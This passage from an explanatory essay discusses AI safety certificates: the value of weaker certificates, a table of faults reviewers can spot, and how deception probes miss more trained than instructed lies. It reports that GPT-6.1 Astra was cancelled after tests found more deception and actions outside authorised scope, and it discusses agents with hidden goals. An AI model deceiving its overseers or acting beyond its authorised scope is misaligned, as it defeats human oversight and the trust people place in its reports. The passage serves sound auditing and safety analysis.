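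The argument also implies that a company unable to make the safety case would build the system anyway, because it could not compete after pausing for many years. The sceptic thinks this may sometimes be the right choice for a company that is more careful than its rivals. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception and more actions outside the authorised scope. So companies do sometimes hold back, but neither decision involved stopping for years. Anews reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason for common standards.

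#### The case for weaker certificates

A certificate that can't support 0.25% may still be useful for smaller harms, such as leaked credentials. A limit of 1 in 10,000 can help the company decide how many leaks to plan for, whether to buy a traffic filter and how quickly staff must be able to change keys. The company can make these decisions without proof that the agent has no hidden goal.

A certificate would also help the developer's customers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found in their robotics example that a company using a general-purpose model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which it could combine with its own controls. Developers don't currently share such documents with customers. With even a modest certificate that specified its distribution and adversary, the robotics company would know which risks it still had to cover.

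Weaker certificates are also useful when the result is bad. OpenAI didn't need an estimate of existential risk to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because evidence of worse behaviour was enough. This use fits the sceptic's advice that, where development will continue regardless of the safety case, the most valuable tests are those that could produce clear evidence of danger or help developers choose better safeguards. A test has little value if a bad result wouldn't change anyone's decision.

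The main danger is that buyers will treat a weak certificate as a strong one. The company can reduce this risk by writing down, before testing starts, which results would make it withhold the agent. Two flagged leaks in 46,200 tasks might be enough for the narrow claim, and any confirmed sign of a hidden goal could be enough for the broad one. If the company can't name a result that would stop the release, reviewers should read the certificate as a description of the tests and give it little weight as a reason to deploy the agent.

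### Faults for a reviewer to look for

Suppose the coding agent's company advertises that "independent tests show with 95% confidence that our agent is safe". Even if the auditor's arithmetic is correct, the sentence presents a limit on one kind of leak as a claim about every danger, leaves out the mix of tasks, and could lead buyers to read 95% as the probability that the agent is safe. The table lists these and other faults, and how a reviewer could recognise each.

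| Fault | Sign | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A broad conclusion from a narrow test | The claim mentions safety or goals, but the evidence counts one kind of event | Risk looks too low |
| An unstated distribution | A rate appears with no account of where the tasks came from | Either way: easy tasks make risk look too low, and hostile ones exaggerate the risk in ordinary use |
| A detector validated only on prompted lies | Its error rates come from models that researchers told to lie | Risk looks too low if trained or spontaneous lies are harder to catch |
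| A certificate kept after the model changed | The version, instructions or tools in use differ from those in the certificate | Unknown, since nobody has tested the new version |
| Multiplied error rates | Several modest tests lead to a tiny probability, with no evidence that their errors are independent | Risk looks too low |
| Selected results | The auditor doesn't report how many versions or test runs came before the successful one | Risk looks too low |
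| Confidence presented as a probability of safety | A percentage describes how likely the system is to be safe, but no prior appears | Risk looks too low where dangerous systems are common |

Measuring a probe's miss rate on instructed lies rather than trained ones can change an audit's result substantially. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Did-You-Lie probe would miss about 37% of instructed lies and 69% of trained ones. Consider an auditor with a 20% prior that the coding agent has a hidden goal. If the agent denied having one and the probe didn't flag the denial, the auditor would report a probability of 8.5% using the miss rate for instructed lies, instead of 15% using the rate for trained lies.

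A reviewer with little time should check the version first, since this takes minutes and a mismatch means the bound no longer applies. Anthropic's policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but models can change faster than that. GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor had been out for less than a month when OpenAI cancelled Astra. If the release had gone ahead and the coding agent had switched to the new model, a 12-month certificate would have stopped applying within weeks.
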